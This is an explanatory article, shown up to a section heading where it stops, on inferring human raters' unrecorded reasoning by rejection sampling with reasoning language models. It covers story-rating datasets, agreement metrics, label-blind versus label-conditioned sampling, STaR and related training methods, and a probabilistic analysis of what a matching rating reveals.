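# Inferring the reasoning behind human ratings by rejection sampling with reasoning language models

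## Ratings, the reasons behind them, and models that rate

People who study machine translation, automatic summaries or student essays often pay readers to score texts, because no formula can tell them how good a text is. The resulting datasets usually contain the texts and scores but not the readers' reasons. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to supply the missing reasons. A reasoning language model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scores the same text many times, and the researchers keep a line of reasoning that ends in the score the readers gave.

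### A score without its reasons

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) presents one such dataset, HANNA, which contains ratings of 1,056 short stories, 96 written by people and the rest by ten text-generating systems. Every story answers a short writing prompt. In one prompt, the afterlife is an arena where you, a former exterminator, fight every insect and animal you ever killed. One system's story opens with the remark that this job was not open to everyone, then moves to a planet that turns into a glade with a golden fish in it. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated the story's complexity 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the dataset doesn't record why. The worker who gave it 3 may have counted the planet and the fish as complex ideas, while the one who gave it 1 may have thought they were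 noise, or either may have been skimming.

Researchers call such a score a Likert rating, which is a whole number on a short ordered scale with a description for each level. The steps need not be equal, so a reader may feel a bigger difference between a 1 and a 2 than between a 3 and a 4. When several people have rated an item, researchers usually combine their scores into a single gold rating, often the median, and treat it as correct. The gold rating for the exterminator story would be 2.

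The descriptions of the levels come from the codebook, the written instructions and scoring rubric that raters receive. Zhang and colleagues print a codebook for complexity, which they credit to HANNA, as an example of how vague codebooks can be. At level 1 a story has no elaborate elements, at level 3 it "has some complexity but lacks depth in certain areas", and at level 5 it is complex and elaborate throughout. A rater still has to decide what counts as an elaborate element, and whether a golden fish adds depth or only confusion.

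The HANNA workers in fact had a more concrete rubric, which is in the appendix to the HANNA paper. It lists five features, such as an intricate plot, realistic characters or an underlying history, and a story needs at least one of them for a 3, two for a 4 and three for a 5. Three workers using this rubric still chose three different levels. Zhang and colleagues write that they prompt their models with each dataset's original codebook, but a model given the vaguer text has different instructions from the human raters.

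Zhang and colleagues name cost, interfaces and incentives as the reasons workers were not asked to explain their ratings, and HANNA's rating task illustrates all three. Chhun and colleagues paid $0.28 for a task they expected to take 90 to 120 seconds, in which a worker read two stories and gave six ratings, including one for complexity. The form's only free-text box asked for the name of the first character in the story, as proof that the worker had read it. Researchers have no similar way to check that a stated reason is the true one, and a worker who wrote a careful paragraph would have earned the same $0.28.

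Other projects give an idea of how long it takes and how much it costs to collect people's reasons. For the benchmark *ERASER* (2019), Jay DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark the passages in a document that support a given label, which is less work than writing out an argument. They averaged 5 minutes per film review, 21 minutes per document in a set of yes-or-no questions, and 31 minutes per medical article, at about $13 an article for annotators with medical training. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), He, Qi and colleagues had 32 trained annotators choose between pairs of chatbot answers, then watch a replay of their own session and explain each choice aloud. Collecting the explanations took roughly five times as long per item as logging the annotators' clicks while they judged.

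He and colleagues had language models predict an annotator's further choices from a few examples of earlier ones, with "neutral" as a third option. On helpfulness, the predictions were right 50.1 percent of the time when the examples showed only choices and 53.7 percent when they also included the spoken reasons, a modest gain. Some researchers pay for reasons on a larger scale. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of story evaluation, lists several collections with recorded reasons, including one of 12,669 stories, but the two collections that researchers cite most, OpenMEVA and HANNA, don't include reasons.

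### Models as raters

Even bare scores are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use an LLM rater, a large language model that receives the codebook and the item as its prompt and returns a score. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) tested four models of the time as raters on HANNA, including the one then behind ChatGPT. The models' average scores for each system ranked the systems much as people's scores had, but agreement on individual stories was moderate to weak. Adding HANNA's detailed guidelines to the prompt did not reliably help, and the models had trouble supporting their explanations with evidence from the story.

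Models have improved a great deal since then, but how well they agree with people still depends heavily on the task. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five models and three people score the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For whether an answer met constraints that anyone could verify, the average correlation was 0.47 between two people and 0.42 between a model and a person, or 88 percent of the human level. For whether the language was acceptable, which they class as subjective, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.21, or 58 percent. They also class a rubric for made-up content as subjective, and there the models reached 66 percent.

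So models agree less with people on subjective tasks for two reasons. People agree less with one another, which limits how well any model can match them, and the models agree with people even less than people agree with each other. On both subjective rubrics, the models agreed with one another about as well as the people did, so they were not scoring at random. They seem to share a standard of their own and apply it wherever the codebook leaves room for interpretation.

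*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) attributes low agreement between an LLM rater and people to the tasks rather than the model. Three volunteers per task checked the LLM's scores. Agreement was highest on a task with an external target to compare against, and on open-ended tasks it fell among the volunteers as well as between them and the model. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) goes further, concluding from a review of earlier work that well-prompted models match or exceed the level of agreement between people, even in subjective domains.

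Part of this dispute is about what the models should be compared with. The average of several raters is less noisy than any one rater, so a model's scores tend to correlate with it more strongly. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the models with the mean of three raters instead of with one rater at a time, the correlation on the verifiable rubric rose from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 between people, although the models' scores had not changed. Their comparison with one rater at a time seems fairer because it treats models and people the same way, but it covers only one set of questions and five models, all released before 2026.

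A model's agreement with human ratings also depends on who supplies the gold ratings, so a claim that a model agrees with humans needs to specify which humans. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used one model to score 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had also rated. Depending on the criterion, the model's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' average, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the model's scores did.

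### Reasoning before the rating

A reasoning language model first produces a passage of working, which may run to many paragraphs, and then the answer. Zhang and colleagues print one such passage about a HANNA story in which a tired man goes home to feed his family and ends up in a game with a genie over the ocean. The passage restates the task, summarizes the story that a person wrote for the same prompt, and then goes through the story being rated. It points out the jarring changes of scene, adds that the mix of the ordinary and the surreal "might intrigue some readers but could also lose them", and ends with a 2 for engagement. The argument is sensible, but HANNA's engagement scale is about the rater's own reaction, and the passage is mostly about how readers in general might react.

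Reasoning before giving a verdict tends to make a model's judgments more accurate. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models with reasoning switched on and off on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. With reasoning on, the largest of the three models gained an average of 10.5 points of accuracy, using 1.8 times the computation. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the four categories, reasoning problems and hard chat comparisons, which improved by about 19 points each. On ordinary chat, where the model was already right 95 percent of the time, it gained one point. Every RewardBench pair has an agreed right choice, so the result may not carry over to questions without one, such as how engaging a story is.

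### The unrecorded trace and its stand-in

Each item *x* has a gold rating *y*. To reach *y*, the rater reads the story, applies the rubric, and settles the cases that the rubric leaves open. Zhang and colleagues call what goes on in the rater's head the latent thinking trace, *t*. It is latent because nobody wrote it down. The inferred trace, *t′*, is text from a model that stands in for *t*, and researchers select it because it ends in *y*.

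Treating *t′* as a recovered *t* confuses two questions, whether it resembles the rater's reasoning and whether it is useful. Resemblance depends on whether the considerations in the inferred trace figured in the rater's own thinking. Inferred traces are useful if they make LLM raters agree more closely with people on new items, either through training on the traces or through a codebook that someone has improved with their help.

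A trace can help a model predict ratings without describing how the rater reasoned. Suppose a tired worker gave the exterminator story a 2 because the text seemed a mess. A trace that reaches 2 by counting characters and plot threads doesn't describe that worker's reasoning. But a model trained on thousands of such traces may still learn that messy stories get low scores, and so agree with people more often. Conversely, "it bored me" may be a true account of an engagement rating and teach a model nothing.

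A rating does not determine the reason behind it, since even one person can give the same rating twice for different reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) directly observed this. Annotators judged whether a statement followed from the evidence, once with a text and once with an image, and explained each judgment. The study compared 850 pairs of explanations from 170 statements on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted between text and image. In 234 pairs the annotator kept both the label and the reason, and in another 157 the annotator kept the label but changed the reason. This proportion would not hold for ordinary ratings, because the evidence changed between judgments and the statements were chosen for their shifting disagreement.

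Resemblance is hard to test because an inferred trace can only be compared with what people report about their own thinking. He and colleagues warn that their annotators may have partly rationalized their choices after the fact, even with a replay to jog their memory. Usefulness is much easier to measure, and Zhang and colleagues set out to study that. They put the validity of the model's reasoning outside their scope and ask whether the traces help "even if imperfect". In their conclusion, they nevertheless describe the traces as "high-fidelity proxies" for the reasoning of human judges, which is a claim about resemblance that better agreement on scores cannot establish.

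### Three measures of agreement

Zhang and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing a model's scores with gold ratings on items held back from training. They report Kendall's tau, an intraclass correlation called ICC3, and the mean squared error (MSE). These metrics differ in which errors they penalize. Suppose five stories have gold ratings of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and three models score them.

| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | Story 5 | Tau | ICC3 | MSE |
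|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold rating | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | | |
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

Kendall's tau, the main measure for Zhang and colleagues, measures only how well two rankings agree in order. It is the number of story pairs that the model and the gold ratings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means the same ranking, −1 the reverse ranking, and 0 no relation. Five stories make ten pairs, but stories 2 and 3 tie, which leaves nine. Model A orders all nine correctly, so its tau is 1. Model B swaps the top two stories, so it has eight pairs right and one wrong, and its tau is 7/9, or 0.78. Model C separates only story 5 from the rest, so it gets four pairs right.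 The usual correction for ties divides 4 by the square root of 9 × 4, which gives 0.67.

ICC3 measures consistency, meaning whether two raters' scores rise and fall together by similar amounts. For two raters, it equals twice their covariance divided by the sum of their variances. A constant difference between the raters doesn't affect this value, so Model A again gets a perfect 1. Model C does badly because it understates differences that the human raters saw.

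The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the model's ratings and the gold ratings, so lower is better. Squaring makes one miss of three points count as much as nine misses of one point. Model A does worst on this measure because it scores every story one point too high, even though it ranks them perfectly. Model C does better despite hardly telling the stories apart, because it gives nearly all of them the same low-to-middling score, which is seldom far off. Which flaw matters more depends on how the model is used. Model A would work well for deciding which of two stories is more complex, but if a teacher used it to pass every essay rated 4 or higher, an essay that deserved a 3 would pass.

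Other versions of the intraclass correlation do penalize a constant difference. Under ICC2, which applies to single ratings, Model A would fall from 1 to 0.72. Chhun and colleagues used ICC2k, the version for averaged ratings, to estimate how reliable the average of HANNA's three workers is. Complexity had the highest reliability of the six criteria at 0.56, while engagement reached 0.46 and surprise only 0.28, so the human scores that a model has to match are not very reliable.

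## How candidate traces are generated and filtered

Rejection sampling produces many candidates and keeps only those that pass a test. To fill in the missing reasons behind ratings, researchers use a reasoning model, called the generator, to write candidate traces. They can prompt it in two ways. In label-blind sampling, the prompt contains the codebook and the item, and researchers use the gold rating only afterwards, to filter the output. In label-conditioned sampling, the prompt also contains the gold rating, and the generator has to produce reasoning that leads to it.

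In label-blind sampling, the generator has to judge the story without seeing the gold rating. Label-conditioned sampling puts that rating in the prompt, so the generator has to defend a judgment that somebody else made. People often conflate the two methods, partly because both end with a trace attached to a human score.

### Sampling without the rating

Label-blind sampling is the main method of Zhang and colleagues. For an item *x* with gold rating *y* and codebook *C*, it goes as follows:

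1. Give the generator *C* and *x*, and ask it to reason step by step and finish with a rating.
2. Do this *k* = 16 times, each time from scratch. The result is sixteen pairs (*t′*₁, *y′*₁), …, (*t′*₁₆, *y′*₁₆), each a trace and the rating at its end.
3. Discard every pair whose rating *y′* differs from *y*.
4. Keep the first trace that remains as the inferred trace *t′*. If none remains, the item gets no trace.

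Zhang and colleagues generated the traces with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b because both models output their full reasoning. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, to 1.0 so that the traces would vary. At a temperature of zero, the generator would write nearly the same trace every time, and fifteen of the sixteen draws would be wasted. Sixteen draws is a compromise between limiting computation and increasing coverage, the share of items for which at least one trace matches.

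When a dataset lists each rater's score, Zhang and colleagues filter the items before step 1. They drop any item whose scores have a standard deviation above 1.0 and take the median score for each of the others. For example, they keep a story rated 1, 2 and 3 but drop one rated 1, 2 and 5.

The printed engagement trace, about the tired man and the genie, shows what the procedure produces. The story's writing prompt is that stories create real universes and that unfinished ones are hellish. Once the genie game begins, hot water leaks, the cold sea shatters a window, the man has a baseball bat and takes a blow to the head, a storm hits, and the text stops. The trace goes through these events, then describes the imagery as vivid but incoherent and the turn from hope to despair as undeveloped. It concludes that engagement is "probably low" and gives a rating of 2, because the story has some interesting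 elements but is hard to follow.

The paper doesn't include the discarded traces for this story, so suppose the first five draws ended in 3, 1, 3, 2 and 2. The first three fail the test. The fourth becomes the inferred trace, and the fifth goes unused even if its argument is better. A trace that ended in 3 might have made the same observations about the genie and the storm but given more weight to the vivid images. It would still fail, because the test depends only on the final number.

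For the same reason, a trace can pass with a mistake in it. Some HANNA stories break off mid-sentence, and under the codebook raters should treat these as if they ended just before the unfinished sentence. In the published trace, the generator nevertheless counts the abrupt ending against the story, since it "might leave readers frustrated". If this was one of the truncated stories, the generator probably broke this rule, and the trace passed because its final rating was 2.

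Keeping the first match is the simplest way to choose among the survivors, but there are others. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), which is about predicting the next item a user will want, describes a selection rule based on probabilities. A large model writes several traces for each user, and a second model, which stays fixed, scores each trace *z* by how much it helps to predict the right item *y* from the user's history *h*:

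Δ = log *p*(*y* | *h*, *z*) − log *p*(*y* | *h*)

The rule keeps the trace with the highest Δ and rejects any trace that doesn't improve on the prediction from the history alone. To apply this to ratings, suppose the scoring model gives the gold rating a probability of 0.3 from the story alone, 0.45 from the story and trace A, and 0.6 from the story and trace B. Then Δ is 0.41 for A and 0.69 for B, so the rule keeps B, regardless of which trace was generated first. Applying this rule to ratings would require removing the final verdict from each trace, because a sentence like "I'd rate it a 2" would raise the probability of a 2 regardless of the reasoning before it.

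### Sampling with the rating in the prompt

The label-conditioned procedure was an answer to a practical problem. Some models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, show users only a short summary of their working, so there is no full trace to collect. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested an alternative, which they call post hoc explanation:

1. Give the generator the item *x* and the gold rating *y*, and ask for several explanations of how someone could arrive at *y*.
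2. Delete every explicit mention of the rating from each explanation.
3. Give what remains to a second model, and have it check whether the reasoning still leads to *y*.
4. Keep the explanations that pass.

Steps 2 and 3 are necessary because the test from label-blind sampling no longer works. A generator with a 2 in its prompt will almost always end with a 2, however poor the argument, so comparing its final rating with the gold rating would filter out almost nothing. The second model therefore has to provide an independent judgment. Phrases such as "this story earns a 2" must be deleted from the explanation first, because the second model could copy the number from them.

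For the genie story, the generator would receive the text and the human raters' engagement score of 2. It might well write something close to the published trace, citing the same jarring scene changes and undeveloped despair. "I'd rate it a 2" is easy to delete from such an explanation, but "Engagement is probably low" is a harder case because it rules out a 4 or a 5 without giving a number. The second model then reads what is left. If the explanation lists only faults, the second model may give the story a 1, and the explanation fails. To pass, the explanation needs to mention enough of the story's merits to justify a score above 1, but not so many that it suggests a 3.

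A label-conditioned explanation may be hard to tell apart from a label-blind trace, although the two are produced differently. The rating in the label-blind trace was open until near the end, so the remark that the odd mixture might intrigue some readers could have tipped it toward a 3. The label-conditioned explanation includes the same remark to explain why the rating isn't a 1.

Deleting the rating from an explanation still leaves the text slanted toward that rating. *READER* (2026) tests this on a system that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text and explains its verdict. After the researchers removed the words for the two labels, a separate classifier predicted the verdict from the explanation alone with 99.8 percent accuracy. The figure would be lower for ratings, because telling a 2 from a 3 is much harder than telling two opposite verdicts apart. Zhang and colleagues want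 some slant, since the remaining text is supposed to lead to the gold rating. But this means an explanation can pass the check simply by being negative to the right degree.

The strictness of the check also depends on what the second model reads. If it receives both the story and the explanation, it may reach a 2 from the story alone, so a useless explanation could pass. If it receives only the explanation, it has to rely on the reasons given but can't check them against the story, so an explanation that invented a dull love scene for the genie story could still lead to a 2.

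When a gold rating is wrong, a label-blind generator will rarely match it, so the item will often end up without a trace. A label-conditioned generator has to produce reasoning for the wrong rating. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, put the gold label into the prompt to produce 252,507 rationales for Chinese language tasks. One of their prompts, printed in English, pairs a question about the meaning of "ility" with one about the meaning of "lily". The pair is labelled "Matched", which looks doubtful, and the model has to give reasoning that leads to that label.

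Shi and colleagues found that incorrect labels led to repetitive and incoherent rationales, so they cleaned the labels first. They kept labels that matched the majority answer of three language models and sent the rest to human annotators. Some rationales still ended in a different answer from the one in the prompt, and they handled these with filtering rules and manual revision. This cleaning method suits tasks like spotting paraphrases, where a disagreement between the models and the label often points to an error. With engagement ratings, a disagreement may only reflect a difference in taste, and sending those items back for correction would push the gold ratings toward the models' ratings.

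Researchers don't have to reveal the rating to a model just because its working is hidden. They could ask GPT-5 to write out an argument in its visible reply and then score the story, without telling it the gold rating, and filter the replies as in label-blind sampling. The post hoc procedure replaces the model's working with an explanation written for a reader and also puts the gold rating in the prompt. When its traces differ in usefulness from those produced by label-blind sampling, either change could be responsible.

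### The cost in model calls

Zhang and colleagues say the label-conditioned procedure is more costly because it takes several rounds of model calls. Whether it really takes more calls depends on how many explanations they requested for each item, which they don't report.

Label-blind sampling takes sixteen calls per item. Since only the first match counts, researchers could make fewer calls by drawing traces one at a time and stopping at the first match. This would take two calls on average if half of the generator's traces match the gold rating, and about eight if one in ten does. With label-conditioned sampling, *m* separately written explanations take *m* calls to write and *m* to check, plus another *m* if a model also does the deleting. Sixteen explanations would take 32 to 48 calls, and five would take 10 to 15, which is fewer than the sixteen used in label-blind sampling.

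The calls also differ in how much compute they take. Every label-blind call produces a full trace, while a checking call needs to return little more than a number. Label-conditioned sampling saves the most compute on items where the generator's ratings seldom match people's, because label-blind sampling can use all sixteen calls on such an item without producing a trace that passes the filter.

### Where the two procedures come from

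Both procedures have an ancestor in a method for teaching a model to reason about questions with known answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had large collections of questions and answers but very few examples of the reasoning in between. Their method, whose name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner, has a model write the missing reasoning and then learn from it:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, and ask it for a rationale and an answer to every question in the dataset.
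2. Keep the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and ask again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in that answer.
4. Train the original model on both sets of rationales, leaving the hints out of the prompts.
5. Go back to step 1 with the newly trained model, and continue until accuracy stops improving.

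Steps 1 and 2 are label-blind sampling with one draw per question. Step 3, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, is label-conditioned. They added it because a model that learns only from its successes gets no training signal from the questions it fails. In one of their examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked "CORRECT" in the list of choices.

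Step 4 leaves out the hints, so the model trains on the hinted rationales as if it had produced them unaided. This is necessary because new questions will come without hints. But it also means the training set mixes hinted and unhinted rationales with nothing to distinguish them.

The hints helped a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters and is very weak by current standards. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, hints raised its accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. Training on the answers alone gave 60.0 percent. In the final round, hinted rationales covered 8.5 percent of the training questions. On grade-school math problems they covered 0.5 percent, and accuracy rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. Hints helped most with addition, where one round of training with them raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1 percent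 to 32 percent.

*STaR* also shows why a label-conditioned trace needs a check by a second model. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues included hints in part of the training data, and the model learned that the hinted answer was always right. One question was about Billy, who bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued in its rationale that he was at an airport, where people wait for flights, but concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station". Train station was the official answer, so the rationale would pass step 3. A second model that read the rationale without its last line would almost certainly pick airport, so the check that Zhang and colleagues use would reject the rationale.

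An alternative to hints is to draw more samples at a higher temperature, as Zhang and colleagues do. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and got consistently worse models than with no hints at all. More random sampling produced more correct answers reached by bad reasoning, and the model's written working became incoherent. Drawing ten samples also took about ten times as long as drawing one. Modern reasoning models stay coherent at temperatures where GPT-J did not, so incoherence is now much less of a concern. Lucky matches are still a problem for ratings, because a model can often match a rating on a five-level scale by chance, just as it can guess the answer to a question with five choices.

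### Later versions

Generating attempts and filtering them by outcome is now routine in training language models. *Marathoner* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work on very long tasks, had a large model, Kimi K3, attempt 53,000 selected computer tasks in three software environments. *Marathoner* kept only the 40,820 attempts whose results passed every automatic test and used them to train a much smaller model. These tests check whether the finished work does what it should, so they are far harder to pass by accident than a test that compares two whole numbers between 1 and 5.

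Researchers also use the method to train models as judges. For *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 judge answers to problems and kept the judgments that matched the known label, which recorded either whether a single answer was correct or which of two answers was preferred. This is label-blind sampling. Much of the material was mathematics, where answers can be checked against a reference answer.

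Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, combined both procedures to train a generative reward model, which writes a critique of one or more candidate answers and scores each one, by default from 1 to 10. They drew three critiques per question without a hint and rejected those whose scores disagreed with the known label. When a question had several answers, this meant rejecting any critique that didn't give the best answer the highest score. If all three critiques were right, they dropped the question as too easy. The model hardly ever scored the answers to some questions correctly, so they also drew one critique with the best answer named in the prompt and rejected it only if its scores were still wrong.

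Liu and colleagues distinguish "non-hinted sampling" from "hinted sampling", but they pooled both kinds of critique as "rejective sampled data". Someone who knew only that name could easily assume that the model had reached every judgment without hints. They noticed that the hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Their filter would not have removed these, because a critique that skips the argument still passes if it gives the best answer the highest score.

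More recent work on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and learns from which attempts succeed, uses hints more cautiously. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes adding a hint only when all the attempts at a problem get the same score, because the model then has nothing to learn from. This is similar to STaR's rule of giving hints only after a failure. The hint is a condensed version of a known solution, and its strength can be adjusted, so it need not give away the whole answer.

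*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the assumption behind STaR's fourth step, that what a model does with a hint will help it without one. It introduces a measure called hint reliance, which estimates whether success with a hint is likely to carry over to the same problem without it, and uses the measure to train a model to write better hints. Researchers could do something similar for ratings by taking an explanation that a generator wrote with the gold rating in its prompt and computing how probable the same text would be without the rating. If the probability fell sharply, the generator would be very unlikely to produce that explanation from the story and the codebook alone.

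## What a matching rating shows, in terms of probability

A generator writes some kinds of traces for a given story far more often than others. Elementary probability is enough to work out which kinds tend to pass the filter and how much a match reveals about the human rater's reasons.

### The trace as a hidden variable

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat a model's reasoning as two random steps. Given a question *x*, the model first writes a rationale *z*, with probability *p*(*z* | *x*). It then gives an answer *y*, with probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). The dataset records only *x* and *y*, so *z* is a hidden, or latent, variable. For ratings, *x* is the item together with its codebook, *z* is the trace without its final verdict, and *y* is the rating. The generator's overall chance of giving the rating *y* adds up all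 the ways of getting there:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The sum is over every trace the generator could write. When *y* is the gold rating, the sum is the item's acceptance probability, *p*.

Now suppose the rating is known and the trace isn't. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each trace in light of the rating:

*p*(*z* | *x*, *y*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)

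Statisticians call this distribution the posterior. It can't be computed directly because the denominator is a sum over far too many texts, but label-blind sampling still draws from it. The generator writes the trace *z* and ends it in *y* with probability equal to the numerator. The filter keeps only the traces that end in *y*, and dividing by *p*(*y* | *x*) makes their probabilities sum to 1. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result from textbook rejection sampling.

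Because the draws are independent, the first match is as fair a draw from the posterior as any other match. Keeping the first match, as Zhang and colleagues do, therefore adds no bias of its own, but picking the most convincing match would.

However, every *p* in these formulas is a probability under the generator. The posterior therefore describes the reasoning that a generator such as DeepSeek-R1 tends to produce when it gives this story a 2. The human rating only determines which of the model's traces are kept.

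Phan and colleagues assume that *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is always 0 or 1, since a good rationale should leave no doubt about the answer. This assumption suits arithmetic better than ratings, where the same observations can lead to a 2 on one draw and a 3 on the next. In an appendix, they extend their method to tasks such as summarizing, where many outputs are acceptable, and warn that a model with good reasoning may still rarely produce the exact output in the dataset.

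### How many draws a match takes

If each draw matches with probability *p*, the first match takes 1/*p* draws on average. All *k* draws miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that the item gets a trace is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The average of this over all items is the expected coverage of the dataset. Researchers who test models on mathematics and programming call this quantity pass@k.

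Suppose the generator rates a story 4 with probability 0.60 and 2 with probability 0.02, with the rest spread over the other ratings. The number of draws out of sixteen that are likely to match the human rating depends on what that rating is.

| Gold rating | Acceptance probability | Average draws to first match | Expected matches in 16 draws | Chance of at least one match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
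| 4 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 9.6 | over 99.9999% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.32 | 28% |

When the gold rating is 4, all sixteen draws fail to match it in about one of every 2.3 million sets of sixteen. When the gold rating is 2, all sixteen fail 72 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of at least one match would take 149 draws.

Zhang and colleagues write that their approach works when the generator is capable enough to "overlap with human judgment". In the formula, the overlap on an item is *p*, the probability that the generator assigns to the human rating. Whether *p* is large enough depends on *k*, the number of draws. With sixteen draws, an item with *p* above 0.17 gets a trace at least 95 percent of the time, while one with *p* below 0.04 usually gets none.

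The items that get traces are therefore a skewed sample. Yao and colleagues point out that a fixed number of draws per question favors the questions a model already finds easy. Suppose *p* is 0.60 for half the stories in a dataset and 0.02 for the other half. If the researchers keep one matching trace per story, about 78 percent of the traces come from the first half. If they keep every match, 97 percent do. Keeping a single match limits the skew, but it still underrepresents the stories on which people and the model disagree, which are the ones a model can learn the most from.

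Phan and colleagues designed their training method, TRICE, partly to keep a model learning from hard questions. It stores one rationale for each question, and the first ones may come from prompts that include the answer. In every round, the model writes new rationales for a batch of questions without being given the answers. A new rationale replaces the stored one only if it ends in the right answer. Training then makes the stored correct rationales more probable and, in the full version, makes failed attempts less probable. The next round starts with the updated model, which makes another attempt at every question in the batch.

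On 27 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE eventually found a rationale that led to the right answer for 98.8 percent of the training questions, compared with 91.6 percent for STaR. On new questions, TRICE was 72.8 percent accurate, compared with 62.0 percent for STaR and 64.6 percent for plain rejection sampling with four draws. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, plain rejection sampling scored 77.9 percent and TRICE 74.7 percent. These figures measure only whether the answers were right, because Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate the reasoning.

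### A match and the reason behind it

Even when a generator overlaps well with human ratings, most of its matching traces can give the wrong reason. Suppose a reader gave the genie story a 2 for engagement because they couldn't follow the jumps between scenes. Suppose 20 percent of the generator's traces give this reason, and 90 percent of those end in a 2. The other 80 percent give a different reason, such as the abrupt ending, and 30 percent of those end in a 2. These numbers are made up for illustration.

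Out of 100 traces, 20 give the reader's reason, and 18 of them pass the filter. Of the remaining 80, 24 pass. So 42 traces pass in total, and 18 of them, or 43 percent, give the reader's reason. Filtering more than doubles the share, but most of the traces that pass still give a reason the reader didn't have.

Increasing *k*, the number of traces drawn, makes an item more likely to get a matching trace, but doesn't make that trace more likely to give the reader's reason. With an acceptance probability of 0.42, sixteen draws produce at least one match 99.98 percent of the time. Even with 1,600 draws, the share of matching traces that give the reader's reason would still be about 43 percent.

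More generally, let *s* be the share of traces with the human's reason, α the chance that such a trace ends in the gold rating, and β the same chance for all other traces. After filtering, the share is

*s*α / (*s*α + (1 − *s*)β)

The effect of filtering depends on the ratio of α to β. The ratio is 3 in the example, and it would have to exceed 4 for the reader's reason to make up a majority after filtering. If α and β are equal, filtering leaves the reason's share unchanged. If α is smaller than β, filtering lowers the share, which would fall from 20 to 8 percent if the 90 and 30 percent were swapped. A reason that the generator never writes, which may well include "it bored me", has a share of zero both before and after filtering.

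Zhang and colleagues justify their filter by saying that reasoning which reaches the human rating is "more likely (but not guaranteed)" to resemble the rater's thinking. In the formula, this means they assume α is larger than β. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) proves a more general version. If better reasoning is at least as likely as worse reasoning to reach the reference answer, the average quality of reasoning under the posterior is no lower than without the filter. The gain equals the covariance between quality and the chance of reaching the answer, divided by *p*. In the example, the gain is 0.096 / 0.42, or about 0.23, which is the rise from 20 to 43 percent.

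Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make the same assumption for mathematics. It is very safe there because they count reasoning as correct only if it is accurate and complete, and such reasoning nearly always leads to the right answer. The assumption has much less support for ratings. No codebook specifies how many points to deduct for a jarring scene change, so the generator's reasoning may identify exactly what bothered the reader and still end with a rating of 3.

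One remedy is to have another model check the reasoning as well as the answer, as Wen and colleagues did. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested this kind of check on 720 correct solutions to math problems, changing one number in the middle of each solution and leaving the final answer alone. Three judge models had approved 93, 98 and 90 percent of the originals, and they approved 93, 98 and 92 percent of the altered versions. Under this kind of check, the gap between right answers and right answers with approved reasoning was 19.7 points for older models and 4.1 for newer ones. The smaller gap can't establish that newer models rarely reach a right answer by bad reasoning, because judges of this kind miss planted errors.

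Checking a reasoning trace for a rating is even harder, because a judge model can compare the trace with the story but not with the reader's reasons, which nobody recorded.

### Matches by luck

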